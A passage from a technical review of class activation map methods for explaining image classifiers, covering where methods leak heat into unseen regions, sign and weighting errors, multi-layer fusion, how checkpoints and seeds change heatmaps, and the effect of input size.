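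The cells in the remaining five rows depend on pixels well below their own blocks, so only the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. This strip is smaller than the area covered by nine rows of cells. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. One set splices pairs of ImageNet photographs, and the other comes from an image generator prompted for one animal stacked on top of another. For each heatmap, they divided the square root of the sum of squared values inside the strip by the same quantity for the whole map.

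| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

The correct value is zero, and only HiResCAM reached it. Each percentage is the square root of the strip's share of the heatmap's squared values, so Grad-CAM's 22.7% means that about 5% of the squared values lay in the strip. A uniform map would score 49%, because the strip covers 24% of the map and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Most methods put less heat in the strip than a uniform map would, but enough to suggest that the second animal mattered. Eigen-CAM, which uses only the activations and ignores the class, did no better than a uniform map.

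Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients and produce the same error, so noisy gradients cannot be the cause. Ablation-CAM weights each channel by how far the score falls when that channel is set to zero, but this is still one weight for the whole grid. HiResCAM avoids this error because it multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which is zero in every masked cell. The experiment did not include LayerCAM, but its formula also multiplies the masked cells by zero, so it must give the same result as HiResCAM.

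HiResCAM's map has a different fault. It is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% is out of the network's reach. Upsampling spreads each cell's value over only that cell's own block, but the blank pixels within reach affect the score through cells further up. A blank area in a HiResCAM map therefore does not prove that the area had no effect on the score.

The paper also contains a theorem about Grad-CAM. It concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and one linear layer whose weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. The filters and the other weights are random, with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell is at least

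$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2,$$

where the grid has $h$ by $w$ cells before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after it, and $m$ is the patch of pixels that the cell covers. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not entirely black, and it is the same in the half that the network uses and the half that it ignores.

The expectation is an average over random networks. In any one of them, the weighted sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the final ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the theorem does not imply that a particular unseen cell will be highlighted. It shows that nothing in Grad-CAM's formula separates the two halves before training. The trained network is evidence that training does not fully correct this.

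Networks that end in global average pooling (GAP) give every cell of the last grid equal weight, so this error does not arise at the layer just before the pooling. It can arise at any earlier layer, where the gradient differs from cell to cell.

### Where the ReLU goes

HiResCAM and LayerCAM agree in the four-cell example because no gradient there is negative. They differ at a cell where one channel contributes +2 to the score and another contributes −3. The cell lowers the score by 1 overall, so HiResCAM sets it to zero. LayerCAM drops the negative gradient before adding and gives the cell a value of 2.

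Cai uses the Shapley value to argue for applying ReLU only once, after the sum. This rule from game theory divides a total among players according to what each adds, on average, to every possible group of the others. With cells as the players and the class score as the total, a cell's Shapley value is, to first order, the sum that HiResCAM computes before its ReLU. Its sign shows whether the cell raised or lowered the class score. Methods that discard negative terms earlier tend to highlight the main object whatever class the user asks about, and Cai calls them good localisers rather than reliable explainers.

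A test by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues supports this. They replaced the final-layer weights of the trained brain-scan classifier with random numbers and compared the maps before and after on 60 scans. A method that explains the classifier should produce a very different map after this change. The rank correlation between old and new maps was 0.27 for HiResCAM and 0.33 for Grad-CAM, but 0.68 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.92 for LayerCAM. The Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM maps probably changed less because random weights leave about half the channels with positive gradients, and adding up a random half of many feature maps gives much the same picture as adding up all of them.

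On the full set of scans, LayerCAM put its peak inside the tumour 30.7% of the time, more often than any other existing method in the comparison. But its map hardly depends on the classifier's final weights, so the score is weak evidence of what the classifier used.

### Logit or probability

Differentiating the softmax probability instead of the logit changes the map at every layer, not only just before GAP. Cai gives the general relation. Let $E_c$ be the map for class $c$ computed from the logit, before ReLU. The map computed from the probability $p_c$ is then

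$$E^{\text{prob}}_c=p_c\sum_{j\ne c}p_j\,(E_c-E_j).$$

This is true at any layer for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, though not for rules that discard negative gradients. The probability map therefore subtracts the maps of the competing classes, each in proportion to its probability. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the Grad-CAM map for the cat also highlighted the dog when it was computed from the logit, but not when it was computed from the probability.

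The logit map shows what raised the cat score, while the probability map shows what favoured "cat" over the other classes.

When the network is almost certain, every $p_j$ for another class is close to zero and the whole probability map shrinks towards zero. Normalising would undo this in exact arithmetic, but computers round. ResNet-18 gave one photograph of an axolotl a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, and the probability map did not highlight the animal, while the logit map did. Cai proposes differentiating the logit plus the logarithm of the probability, which keeps the subtraction and does not vanish.

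Some classifiers use a sigmoid function to give each class an independent probability, so that one image can have several labels. For these classifiers, it hardly matters whether the map is computed from the logit or the probability. The gradient of the sigmoid probability is $p_c(1-p_c)$ times the gradient of the logit, and normalising a Grad-CAM or HiResCAM map removes this positive constant. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used a sigmoid for their photographs, so their choice of the probability affects only their scan results. Papers do not always make clear which one they used. Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM software that uses softmax probabilities, and they note that the logits of a third party's model may be hard to access.

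### Weights with the wrong sign

XGrad-CAM gives each channel one weight, the average of its gradients weighted by its values:

$$w^c_k=\frac{\sum_{i,j}g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}}.$$

This is an ordinary weighted average of the gradients when the channel's values are non-negative, but with negative values the result can fall far outside the gradients' range. For example, if a channel has the values 4 and −5 in two cells, with gradients 1 and 0.5, the weight is (4 − 2.5)/(−1) = −1.5, although both gradients are positive. If the −5 were −3.9 instead, the weight would be 20.5.

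Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute XGrad-CAM's below-chance lift on the brain scans to their classifiers' activation function, Swish. Swish is a smooth alternative to ReLU that lets some negative values through. On the photographs, XGrad-CAM was above chance but still weak. Its peak fell on the object in 61.3% of images, compared with 89.0% for Grad-CAM.

Swish is probably not the main cause, because the study used values from before the activation function, where a ReLU network also has negative values. Cai tested ResNet-18, a ReLU network, at its last convolution, which also comes before the activation. The measure was the average drop in the class probability when the network is given only what the map highlights, so lower is better. The drop was 48.4% for XGrad-CAM, 20.0% for Grad-CAM and 72.3% for a map with random channel weights. At the layer just before the pooling, XGrad-CAM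 and Grad-CAM are identical. In a ReLU network, it is therefore better to apply XGrad-CAM to the values after the activation.

Decompositions can go wrong in a similar way, since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used the main channel pattern directly as channel weights, their software returned the pattern with the wrong sign for every brain scan. ReLU then kept the background and removed the tumour, giving a lift of 0.02. Flipping the sign raised the lift to 1.87. The full SVD-Fusion CAM avoids the problem because it multiplies two singular vectors whose signs flip together.

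### Combining maps from several layers

Layer fusion is meant to combine the class information of deep layers with the finer spatial resolution of shallow ones in a single heatmap. The methods differ mainly in how they use the shallow maps.

LayerCAM's weighting was designed with shallow layers in mind. It weights each cell by that cell's own positive gradient, which keeps only the edges that raise the class score. A single weight for the whole channel would keep the sofa's stripes along with the cat's whiskers. LayerCAM then combines the maps from several depths. Englebert and colleagues ran it on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the layers where the grid size changes and applying extra scaling to the two shallowest. They found that the maps gained resolution but inherited noise from the gradients. The LayerCAM scores on the brain scans do not test this fusion, because Shahbodaghkhan and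 colleagues ran every existing method at the deepest layer only.

Englebert and colleagues' alternative, Poly-CAM, needs no gradients. It starts from the deepest map and works towards the input, using each shallower map only to set how heat is spread within a block. Suppose a deep cell has the value 6 and covers four shallow cells with values 1, 1, 1 and 5. Dividing these by their mean of 2 gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, and multiplying by 6 gives 3, 3, 3 and 15. Ignoring the smoothing from interpolation, the block's average is still 6, so a strong edge in the background cannot make its block hotter on average than the object.

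RefineCAM, from Domeniconi and colleagues, resizes the maps from a chosen set of layers to match the image, scales their values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the shallow map by all the deeper ones. For example, if a whisker and a sofa stripe both have the value 0.9 in the shallow map, and a single deeper map has 0.8 for the whisker and 0.1 for the stripe, the products are 0.72 and 0.09. The deeper maps therefore filter the shallow one, and any region where one of them is zero is also zero in the product.

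Domeniconi and colleagues tried this with five CAM methods on four networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored the maps with ARCC, their own measure, which combines faithfulness, compactness and stability and has a maximum of 1. The score rose in 13 of the 20 pairings of method and network. On ResNet-18, Grad-CAM++ rose from 0.37 to 0.51 and Score-CAM from 0.37 to 0.54. On Swin-Tiny, a transformer, the score fell for four of the five methods, including Grad-CAM++, which went from 0.15 to 0.07.

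The comparison favours RefineCAM, because the unrefined maps all came from the shallowest layer, which almost nobody uses alone. It shows that deep maps clean up shallow ones, but does not establish whether the result beats an ordinary map from the last layer. Part of the gain may also come from contrast. Multiplying the maps scored higher than taking their geometric mean, 0.63 against 0.57 for Grad-CAM++ in a smaller test. Both methods rank the pixels in the same order, and the faithfulness part of the score depends only on that order, so the difference must come from compactness or stability.

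*Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer. It scores each layer's importance by the mean (or the maximum) of its channel weights. A few layers often have far larger scores than the rest and would dominate the combined map, so the user sets a percentile and the method lowers every score above it to that level. If the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 40 and the user chooses the 50th percentile, the limit is 2.5 and the scores become 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5. The method then rescales the scores and uses them to weight the maps. A higher percentile gives deep layers more weight relative to early ones.

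On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 that DenseNet-121 classified correctly, Winsor-CAM reached a mean IoU of 0.469, against 0.390 for Grad-CAM at the last layer. For the Winsor-CAM score, Wall and colleagues tried 11 percentiles on each image and kept the one that best matched the annotation. They describe this as an upper bound that simulates an expert user, but a real user has no annotation to check against.

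| Method on DenseNet-121 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.390 |
| Plain average over all layers | 0.428 |
| Winsor-CAM, one percentile for all images | 0.441–0.445 |
| Winsor-CAM, best percentile for each image | 0.469 |

Of the total gain of 0.079 on DenseNet, averaging the layers accounts for 0.038 and choosing the percentile using the ground truth accounts for at least 0.024. That leaves at most 0.017 for the weighting and clipping. Averaging did not help on the other three networks, and on ResNet-50 it lowered the IoU from 0.347 to 0.319. DenseNet may be a special case because its last convolution supplies only a small share of the channels that the classifier uses, which makes the last-layer map a weak baseline. On ResNet-50, even the best percentile for each image gave an IoU of only 0.363, so a fixed percentile may not beat Grad-CAM there.

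### Fusion with and without cell-by-cell weights

These studies either change the weighting and the number of layers together or compare against a weak baseline. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran a cleaner test by applying the same fusion rule to the same two layers with two weighting schemes, both of which decompose the gradients. SVD-Grad-CAM reduces the result to one weight per channel (a scalar weight), while SVD-Fusion CAM keeps a separate weight for each cell (a spatial weight).

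| | Scans, one layer | Scans, fused | Photographs, one layer | Photographs, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, scalar weights | 20.5% | 18.7% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Pointing game, spatial weights | 25.8% | 43.3% | 91.2% | 94.7% |
| Median lift, scalar weights | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| Median lift, spatial weights | 2.19 | 2.31 | 1.72 | 1.71 |

On the brain scans, fusion lowered the pointing game score by 1.8 points with scalar weights and raised it by 17.5 points with spatial weights. The finer layer is far from the pooling, so its gradients vary widely from cell to cell, and averaging them into scalar weights discards the positional information the layer was meant to add. On the photographs, where most objects fill many cells even on the coarse grid, fusion made little difference with either type of weight.

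The test used layers and relative weights that the researchers had chosen to suit SVD-Fusion CAM, so the scalar method might lose less, or even gain, with settings tuned for it. They also did not fuse HiResCAM maps. HiResCAM weights each cell separately and needs no decomposition, and on the scans its single-layer pointing-game score of 25.4% was almost the same as SVD-Fusion CAM's. If fusion helped HiResCAM just as much, the benefit would come from weighting each cell separately, and the decomposition would add little.

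## Choosing how long to train and which checkpoint to explain

Two checkpoints from the same training run can classify an image identically but produce different heatmaps, even when the layer and weighting rule are the same.

### Why maps move after accuracy levels off

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. The loss function also depends on how confident the network is, so training keeps adjusting the weights even for images the network already classifies correctly.

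Consider a network that makes a single yes-or-no decision and ends in GAP, a linear classifier and a sigmoid. Write $m_k$ for the mean of feature map $k$ and $p$ for the probability of the correct answer, "yes". With the usual loss, $-\log p$, and a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of each adjustment, one training step on the image changes the classifier weight of channel $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k=\eta\,(1-p)\,m_k.$$

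This is zero for an active channel only if $p$ equals 1, and a sigmoid's output is always below 1. Channels with higher means also gain more weight, so the map can change shape as well as scale.

In the network with four cells and two channels, the means are 1 and 0.5, so channel 1's weight grows twice as fast as channel 2's. Suppose the feature maps stay the same and training continues on this image until the two weights have grown by 2 and 1.

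| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of channel 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight of channel 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Logit | 4 | 6.5 |
| Probability of "yes" | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Original CAM, top left | 8 | 16 |
| Original CAM, bottom right | 8 | 10 |
| Bottom right after normalising | 1 | 0.63 |

The network predicts "yes" at both checkpoints, but by the later one the bottom-right cell has lost more than a third of its brightness relative to the top-left cell. The map then changes more slowly, because the factor $1-p$ is about 12 times smaller at the later checkpoint. In real training, images the network still misclassifies keep producing large weight adjustments. Because all images share the same weights, these adjustments also change the maps of correctly classified images.

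Training usually changes the feature maps too. The loss pushes every value in channel $k$ by the same amount, proportional to $(1-p)\,w_k/Z$, but training can change these values only by changing the filters in earlier layers. Those filters respond to image content, so changing them raises some cells more than others.

Engineers often start with a network trained on another dataset, freeze its convolutional layers (the backbone), and train a new classifier on top. The feature maps then stay the same, but the heatmap can still change because training changes the classifier weights, as it did in the example.

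Networks that keep learning after deployment show the same drift. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, studied methods that adjust a trained classifier to unlabelled tissue images from a new hospital. They compared maps from before and after the adjustment using an index that averages six measures of similarity and equals 1 for an unchanged map. One method, Tent, adjusts the network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. On average it changed the AUC (the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one) by only 0.001. But the index fell to 0.890 with one adjustment per batch of images and to 0.864 with eight, so most of the change came with the first adjustment.

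This evidence about CAMs is indirect because the main maps came from Integrated Gradients, which scores individual pixels. When Bahumanya and colleagues repeated the comparison with Grad-CAM, the adaptation methods ranked in a similar but far from identical order (a correlation of 0.56).

In their results, T3A, which updates only the classifier's template for each class, scored a perfect 1.000 for stability while the AUC fell by 0.134. A map of a class score depends on the classifier, so these maps probably came from the original classifier rather than the updated one. Anyone who updates a classifier needs to recompute its maps with the new weights, even if the backbone is frozen.

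### The best epoch for finding objects

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) provides an early measurement of how much training settings matter for networks that learn to locate objects from class labels alone. Its main score was the share of images in which a box drawn from the heatmap had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, using the threshold that worked best over the whole dataset. Varying the number of epochs and the batch size (the number of images processed per adjustment) changed this score by about 10 percentage points.

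The figure appears in a remark in their appendix, without a breakdown by network or dataset. It also covers epochs and batch size together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training length. In response, Choe and colleagues fixed the batch size at 32 and the number of epochs at 10 for ImageNet and OpenImages and 50 for CUB (a set of photographs of 200 bird species).

They also found that the best checkpoint for locating objects was often a poor classifier. For their main results, they chose the training settings and checkpoint that gave the best localisation on a separate set of annotated images. With original CAM on a VGG network, the chosen checkpoint located the bird in 71.1% of CUB test images but named the species correctly in only 26.8%. A fixed blob in the centre of the image would have located the bird in 59.7%.

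Localisation usually improved as training went on, but in some cases, including CAM on OpenImages, it peaked early and then declined. Choe and colleagues did not determine why. One plausible explanation is that a network can find a bird using features all birds share, but telling similar species apart is easier if it focuses on a small part such as the beak. The map would then shrink towards that part, making the box too small.

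After the paper was accepted, the researchers withdrew the practice of choosing the best checkpoint and recommended the final one. Localisation fluctuates so much in early epochs that they consider the peak to be noise. Noise can raise the best score substantially. If 50 checkpoints had scores that varied independently around one level with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would average about 4.5 points above it. The chosen checkpoint may really locate objects better than its neighbours, but another run would probably peak at a different epoch and by a different amount.

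Using the final checkpoint makes sense for comparing methods. For explaining a deployed classifier, the right checkpoint is the deployed one, even if an earlier one gives neater maps. Someone who only needs bounding boxes can reasonably choose the checkpoint that localises objects best, provided they have annotated images to choose with and report the score on separate annotated images.

### Chest X-rays at epochs 8 and 19

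In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) measured how much class activation maps change between two checkpoints. They trained DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, all starting from ImageNet weights, to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. For each test image, they made one map at epoch 8 and another at epoch 19, kept the area above 20% of the normalised range in each, and computed the overlap (IoU) of the two areas.

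They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, so that changes in the maps would not reflect corrected mistakes.

| | DenseNet201 | ResNet50V2 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, epoch 8 | 0.935 | 0.911 | 0.767 |
| F1 score, epoch 19 | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| Overlap, LayerCAM | 0.699 | 0.519 | 0.777 |
| Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | 0.690 | 0.383 | 0.643 |
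| Correlation, LayerCAM | 0.368 | 0.403 | 0.220 |
| Correlation, Grad-CAM++ | 0.345 | 0.506 | 0.386 |

The F1 score, averaged here over the classes, combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. DenseNet201 is the clearest example of maps changing while performance barely changed. Its F1 score rose by only 0.006, yet map overlap was about 0.7 under both methods.

InceptionV3 had the most stable maps under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 had the most stable maps under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that we can't call a network's explanations stable without naming the heatmap method. This change in ranking is the paper's central evidence, but there are several reasons to treat it cautiously.

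The difference between the maps reflects both the extra epochs and a change in which layers were learning, so the experiment does not isolate training length. At epoch 8 the backbone was still frozen, so the feature maps were the ones learned from ImageNet. After epoch 10, the researchers unfroze the backbone and cut the learning rate to a tenth. Comparing epoch 8 with epoch 10, and epoch 12 with epoch 19, would separate the two effects. These comparisons are possible because the researchers saved a checkpoint at every epoch.

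They also report no repeated runs. The standard deviations in the paper, such as 0.128 for InceptionV3 under LayerCAM, describe variation between images, and the significance tests also treat the images as the sample. With one run per network, nobody can tell whether DenseNet201's maps are stable because of its design or just happened to be stable in this run.

The averages depend heavily on tuberculosis, the rarest class. Elangovan and Ting take the mean within each class, which already makes rare and common classes count equally, but then weight those means by the inverse of class frequency. At most 141 tuberculosis images therefore carry 52.8% of the weight. If the five classes are weighted equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.032, while DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ grows from 0.047 to 0.114. In the paper's own test on individual images, the LayerCAM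 gap is only 0.019, which the appendix rates as negligible. The reversal remains, but most of it comes from Grad-CAM++.

The overlap score has no baseline either. Two unrelated areas that each cover 87% of the image would have an IoU of about 0.77, so a high overlap may only mean that both maps are broad. The correlations between the full maps suggest this matters. InceptionV3 had the highest overlap under LayerCAM but the lowest correlation, and ResNet50V2 had the lowest overlap under both methods but the highest correlation. Using correlation instead of overlap would have reversed the ranking, even with the same heatmap method.

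The InceptionV3 result is odd for another reason. The explained layer was "mixed10", which in the standard Keras code feeds directly into GAP. If a single linear classifier follows, as the paper describes, the gradient is the same at every cell of a channel. The channel weights are then

$$\text{LayerCAM: }\frac{\max(0,w_k)}{Z},\qquad \text{Grad-CAM++: }\frac{\max(0,w_k)}{2+w_k m_k}.$$

The term $w_k m_k$ is one channel's contribution to the logit. InceptionV3 has 2,048 channels at this layer, so that contribution is usually tiny compared with 2. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ should therefore produce nearly the same map after normalising, and nearly the same overlap between epochs. The measured overlaps differ by 0.134, and for COVID-19 images by 0.316 (0.720 against 0.404). The likely cause is a difference in the code; for example, only one method may have discarded negative gradients. If so,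 the result would still depend on the software, but it would be little evidence of how the two methods themselves differ.

### Should maps change as a network learns?

Elangovan and Ting argue that if a network gives the same correct diagnosis at two stages of training but highlights different parts of the lung, its reasoning is inconsistent and clinicians have grounds to distrust it. They recommend preferring networks whose maps stay stable under several methods. Their argument assumes that an image has one correct set of evidence and that the network had already found it at the earlier checkpoint.

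When a map changes but the prediction doesn't, often nothing has gone wrong. When Selvaraju and colleagues retrained their classifier of doctors and nurses on more balanced data, the maps moved from faces to stethoscopes and white coats, and accuracy improved. Many doctors whom both versions classified correctly could have had very different maps, and the change would have been an improvement. A map can also be stable because the method barely responds to the network. LayerCAM's maps of brain scans hardly changed when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the classifier's final weights with random numbers.

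Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, start from the opposite expectation, that a network's maps should change as it learns because its weights change. They tested seven saliency methods on convolutional networks and transformers, using five image datasets. They saved checkpoints during ordinary training instead of randomising weights, because a user might really have such networks.

They compared maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines differences in brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. Their score has two parts. Consistency is the average SSIM between maps when a change to the image, such as a flip, leaves the prediction the same (they flip the map back first). Sensitivity is the average of $1-\text{SSIM}$ when a change to the image or the weights alters the prediction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

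$$\text{COSE}=\frac{2\times\text{sensitivity}\times\text{consistency}}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{consistency}}.$$

A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5 scores 0.64. Grad-CAM had the highest average, 64.7%, just ahead of BlurIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, at 63.2%.

This assumes that a different answer requires a different map, which can be false when a network uses the same region in a different way. Two checkpoints may both use the colour of a bird's chest but predict different species, and accurate maps would then look alike. On CUB, Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 scored only 44.0%. Daroya and colleagues attribute the low scores on this dataset to the broad areas that CAM methods highlight, but some of the similarity between maps may accurately reflect what the network used.

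They also found that Grad-CAM maps from more accurate checkpoints looked more like the final map, and concluded that Grad-CAM reflects how the model's behaviour changes. The evidence for this is weak, because later checkpoints are usually more accurate and their weights are closer to the final weights. Their maps would therefore tend to resemble the final map whether or not the maps tracked accuracy.

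The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because no pair of maps could enter both calculations. Elangovan and Ting count only images with the same correct answer at both checkpoints, while the sensitivity score counts only cases where the answer changed. When the answer is unchanged, a map should be judged by whether it followed the evidence the network uses, not by whether it moved. One way to check is to cover a region that is bright only at the later checkpoint and see how far the class score falls at each checkpoint. A larger fall at the later one would support the new map. If the score falls equally at both, the map moved without a matching change in what the network uses.

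### Variation between random seeds

Two training runs of the same length can give different maps if they use different random seeds. The seed determines the starting values of untrained weights, the order of the training images and any random cropping or flipping. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) cites earlier experiments by Woerl and colleagues in which networks with different starting weights produced different saliency maps.

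Ye and Farnia measured something close to seed variation for Grad-CAM. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared the maps for the same test images. They also compared two ResNet-50 checkpoints from TorchVision that had been trained with different recipes.

| Grad-CAM maps from two ResNet-50 networks | SSIM | Overlap of the 500 brightest pixels |
|---|---|---|
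| Different training images | 0.872 | 0.110 |
| Different training recipes | 0.729 | 0.070 |

The maps appear to agree closely when measured by SSIM, but hardly at all when measured by overlap. Coarse, smooth maps tend to have a high SSIM because they share large areas of little heat. Ye and Farnia partly recognise this when they mention the maps' block-like patterns. Overlap is a strict measure because, on a 224-pixel image, 500 pixels are about half of one cell in a 7 by 7 grid, so moving the peak to the next cell can reduce the overlap to zero. Broadly, the networks agreed on the general area but often not on the brightest cell.

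Neither comparison isolates the effect of the seed. The first also changes the training data, which probably makes the maps differ more than a new seed alone would, and the second changes many training settings at once.

The same paper contains a theorem about training length. It concerns the effect of replacing one training image on a simple gradient map, which scores each pixel by the gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel. Ye and Farnia define the stability error through the distance between a network's map and the average map over many possible training sets. The error is the largest amount by which replacing one training image can change that distance, averaged over the randomness of training. For $n$ training images and $T$ training steps, they prove that it is at most

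$$\frac{(1+\beta c)\,\Gamma}{n-1}\,(2cL)^{1-a}\,T^{a},\qquad\text{where } a=\frac{\beta c}{1+\beta c}.$$

$L$ and $\beta$ limit how steeply the loss and its gradient can change, the learning rate at step $t$ is at most $c/t$, and $\Gamma$ depends on the network. If $\beta c=1$, quadrupling the number of steps doubles the bound, and doubling the number of training images roughly halves it.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that longer training makes maps less stable. It also covers gradients at the pixels, not CAMs, and the paper's experiments varied the amount of smoothing rather than the number of steps. The theorem is a reason to suspect that training length matters, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the effect on a heatmap.

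Similar average scores across seeds don't show that a second training run would give the same map for a particular patient. Cedro and Chlebus trained each of their networks with three seeds and found that localisation scores barely changed, with a standard deviation between seeds of at most 0.05 for Grad-CAM. But two runs could both score 50% if one run's maps found the object in half of the images and the other run's maps found it in the remaining half.

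### Pretrained and untrained starting weights

The starting weights also affect the trained network. Cedro and Chlebus compared networks trained from scratch with pretrained versions of the same designs. ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, and DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They ran 60 comparisons across five explanation methods, three datasets and two scores. Pretraining made localisation significantly better in 15 comparisons and significantly worse in 15, with no significant difference in the other 30.

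Despite the even split, every significant Grad-CAM comparison (six of 12) favoured pretraining. The table gives their localisation score, the share of top-ranked pixels inside the annotated region.

| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pet photographs | 0.373 | 0.458 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.229 | 0.266 |
| Collapsed lungs | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The gain was largest for pets, which is unsurprising because ImageNet contains many photographs of cats and dogs. Two of the six significant results are less reliable because they come from the DenseNet on COVID-19 X-rays, whose pretrained version did not meet the researchers' criterion for finishing training. The tests also treat 600 images as the sample, although each group includes only three trained networks.

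Cedro and Chlebus also trained the pretrained networks in two stages, first with a frozen backbone and then with all layers learning at a lower rate, while the networks trained from scratch had only one stage. Both groups used early stopping, which ends training when performance on a separate validation set stops improving, so the number of epochs varied between runs. Part of the gain for Grad-CAM may therefore come from the schedule rather than the starting weights.

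### How to compare checkpoints

To find out how much training length affects a map, researchers need to know how much maps differ between runs of equal length.

1. **Fix everything except the weights.** Choose the test images, class, layer, weighting rule and input size before looking at any maps. Explain the same class at every checkpoint, even where the prediction changes.
2. **Train several runs that differ only in their seed.** Three runs give three pairs to compare, and five give ten. Use the same starting backbone, learning-rate schedule and number of epochs in each. If the backbone is pretrained, all runs should begin from the same pretrained weights, as they would in practice.
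3. **Save checkpoints at regular intervals.** Record the accuracy, the loss and each test image's logits alongside them. Note when any layer is unfrozen or the learning rate changes, and avoid comparing checkpoints across such a change if the question is about training length.
4. **Compare areas of a fixed size.** Keeping the brightest 20% of pixels in every map, for example, means that broad maps gain no advantage. Two unrelated areas of this size have an IoU of about 0.11, which provides a baseline. A rank correlation between the full maps is a useful second measure.
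5. **Measure overlap within and between runs.** Compute it for two checkpoints of the same run, for equally long runs with different seeds, and for runs that differ in both seed and length.

Suppose the results for epochs 20 and 30 are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Maps compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Same run, epochs 20 and 30 | 0.70 |
| Different seeds, both at epoch 20 | 0.50 |
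| Different seeds, both at epoch 30 | 0.50 |
| Different seeds, epoch 20 and epoch 30 | 0.48 |

Within a run, the maps changed noticeably over the last ten epochs, but changing the seed changed them more. Maps from different seeds were almost as similar at different epochs as at the same epoch, so ten more epochs had little effect that would recur with another seed. If the similarity between maps from different seeds at different epochs had been only 0.30, training length would have had a consistent effect beyond the variation between seeds.

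The checkpoint from epoch 20 of a 30-epoch run differs from the final checkpoint of a 20-epoch run, because most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. Choe and colleagues, for example, divided it by ten every three epochs on ImageNet. Saved checkpoints from one run show how maps develop under that schedule. To compare a 20-epoch schedule with a 30-epoch one, researchers have to train both to completion, with several seeds each.

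## Choosing the input size

Researchers may shrink a hospital's chest X-ray from 2,500 pixels wide to 224 before giving it to the network. Shrinking the image removes fine detail and leaves the heatmap with fewer cells, and published results often don't separate the two effects.

### Three meanings of resolution

Papers use the word "resolution" for three sizes. The training size is the size of the images during training, and it affects the weights. The explanation size is the size of the image given to the trained network to make the map, and it sets the number of cells in the map's grid. Most people explain a network at its training size, so the training size usually sets the grid too. The display size is the size of the heatmap after upsampling, and it changes neither the weights nor the grid.

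For a layer with a stride of 32, the grids are as follows.

| Input size | Grid | Cells | Share of the image width per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 14.3% |
| 512 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 6.3% |
| 1024 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 3.1% |

A cell covers 32 pixels of the input in every row, but those pixels are a smaller part of the picture when the input is larger.

When a paper describes its heatmaps as 224 by 224 pixels, that is their display size. In *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), for example, a heatmap of this size is enlarged from a 7 by 7 grid. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (*CAMERAS*, 2021) calculate that interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in a map enlarged this way. Bilinear interpolation gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells, so the heatmap shows 0.5 midway between a cell of 0.8 and a cell of 0.2,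 whatever the image contains there.

### Finer grids from the same input

Removing late layers also gives more cells, without a larger input. Zhou and colleagues called the grid size of the last convolutional layer before GAP the "mapping resolution", and found that networks located objects better when it was higher. They removed late layers from GoogLeNet, VGG and AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. This gave VGG a grid of 14 by 14 and AlexNet one of 13 by 13. Top-1 classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet.

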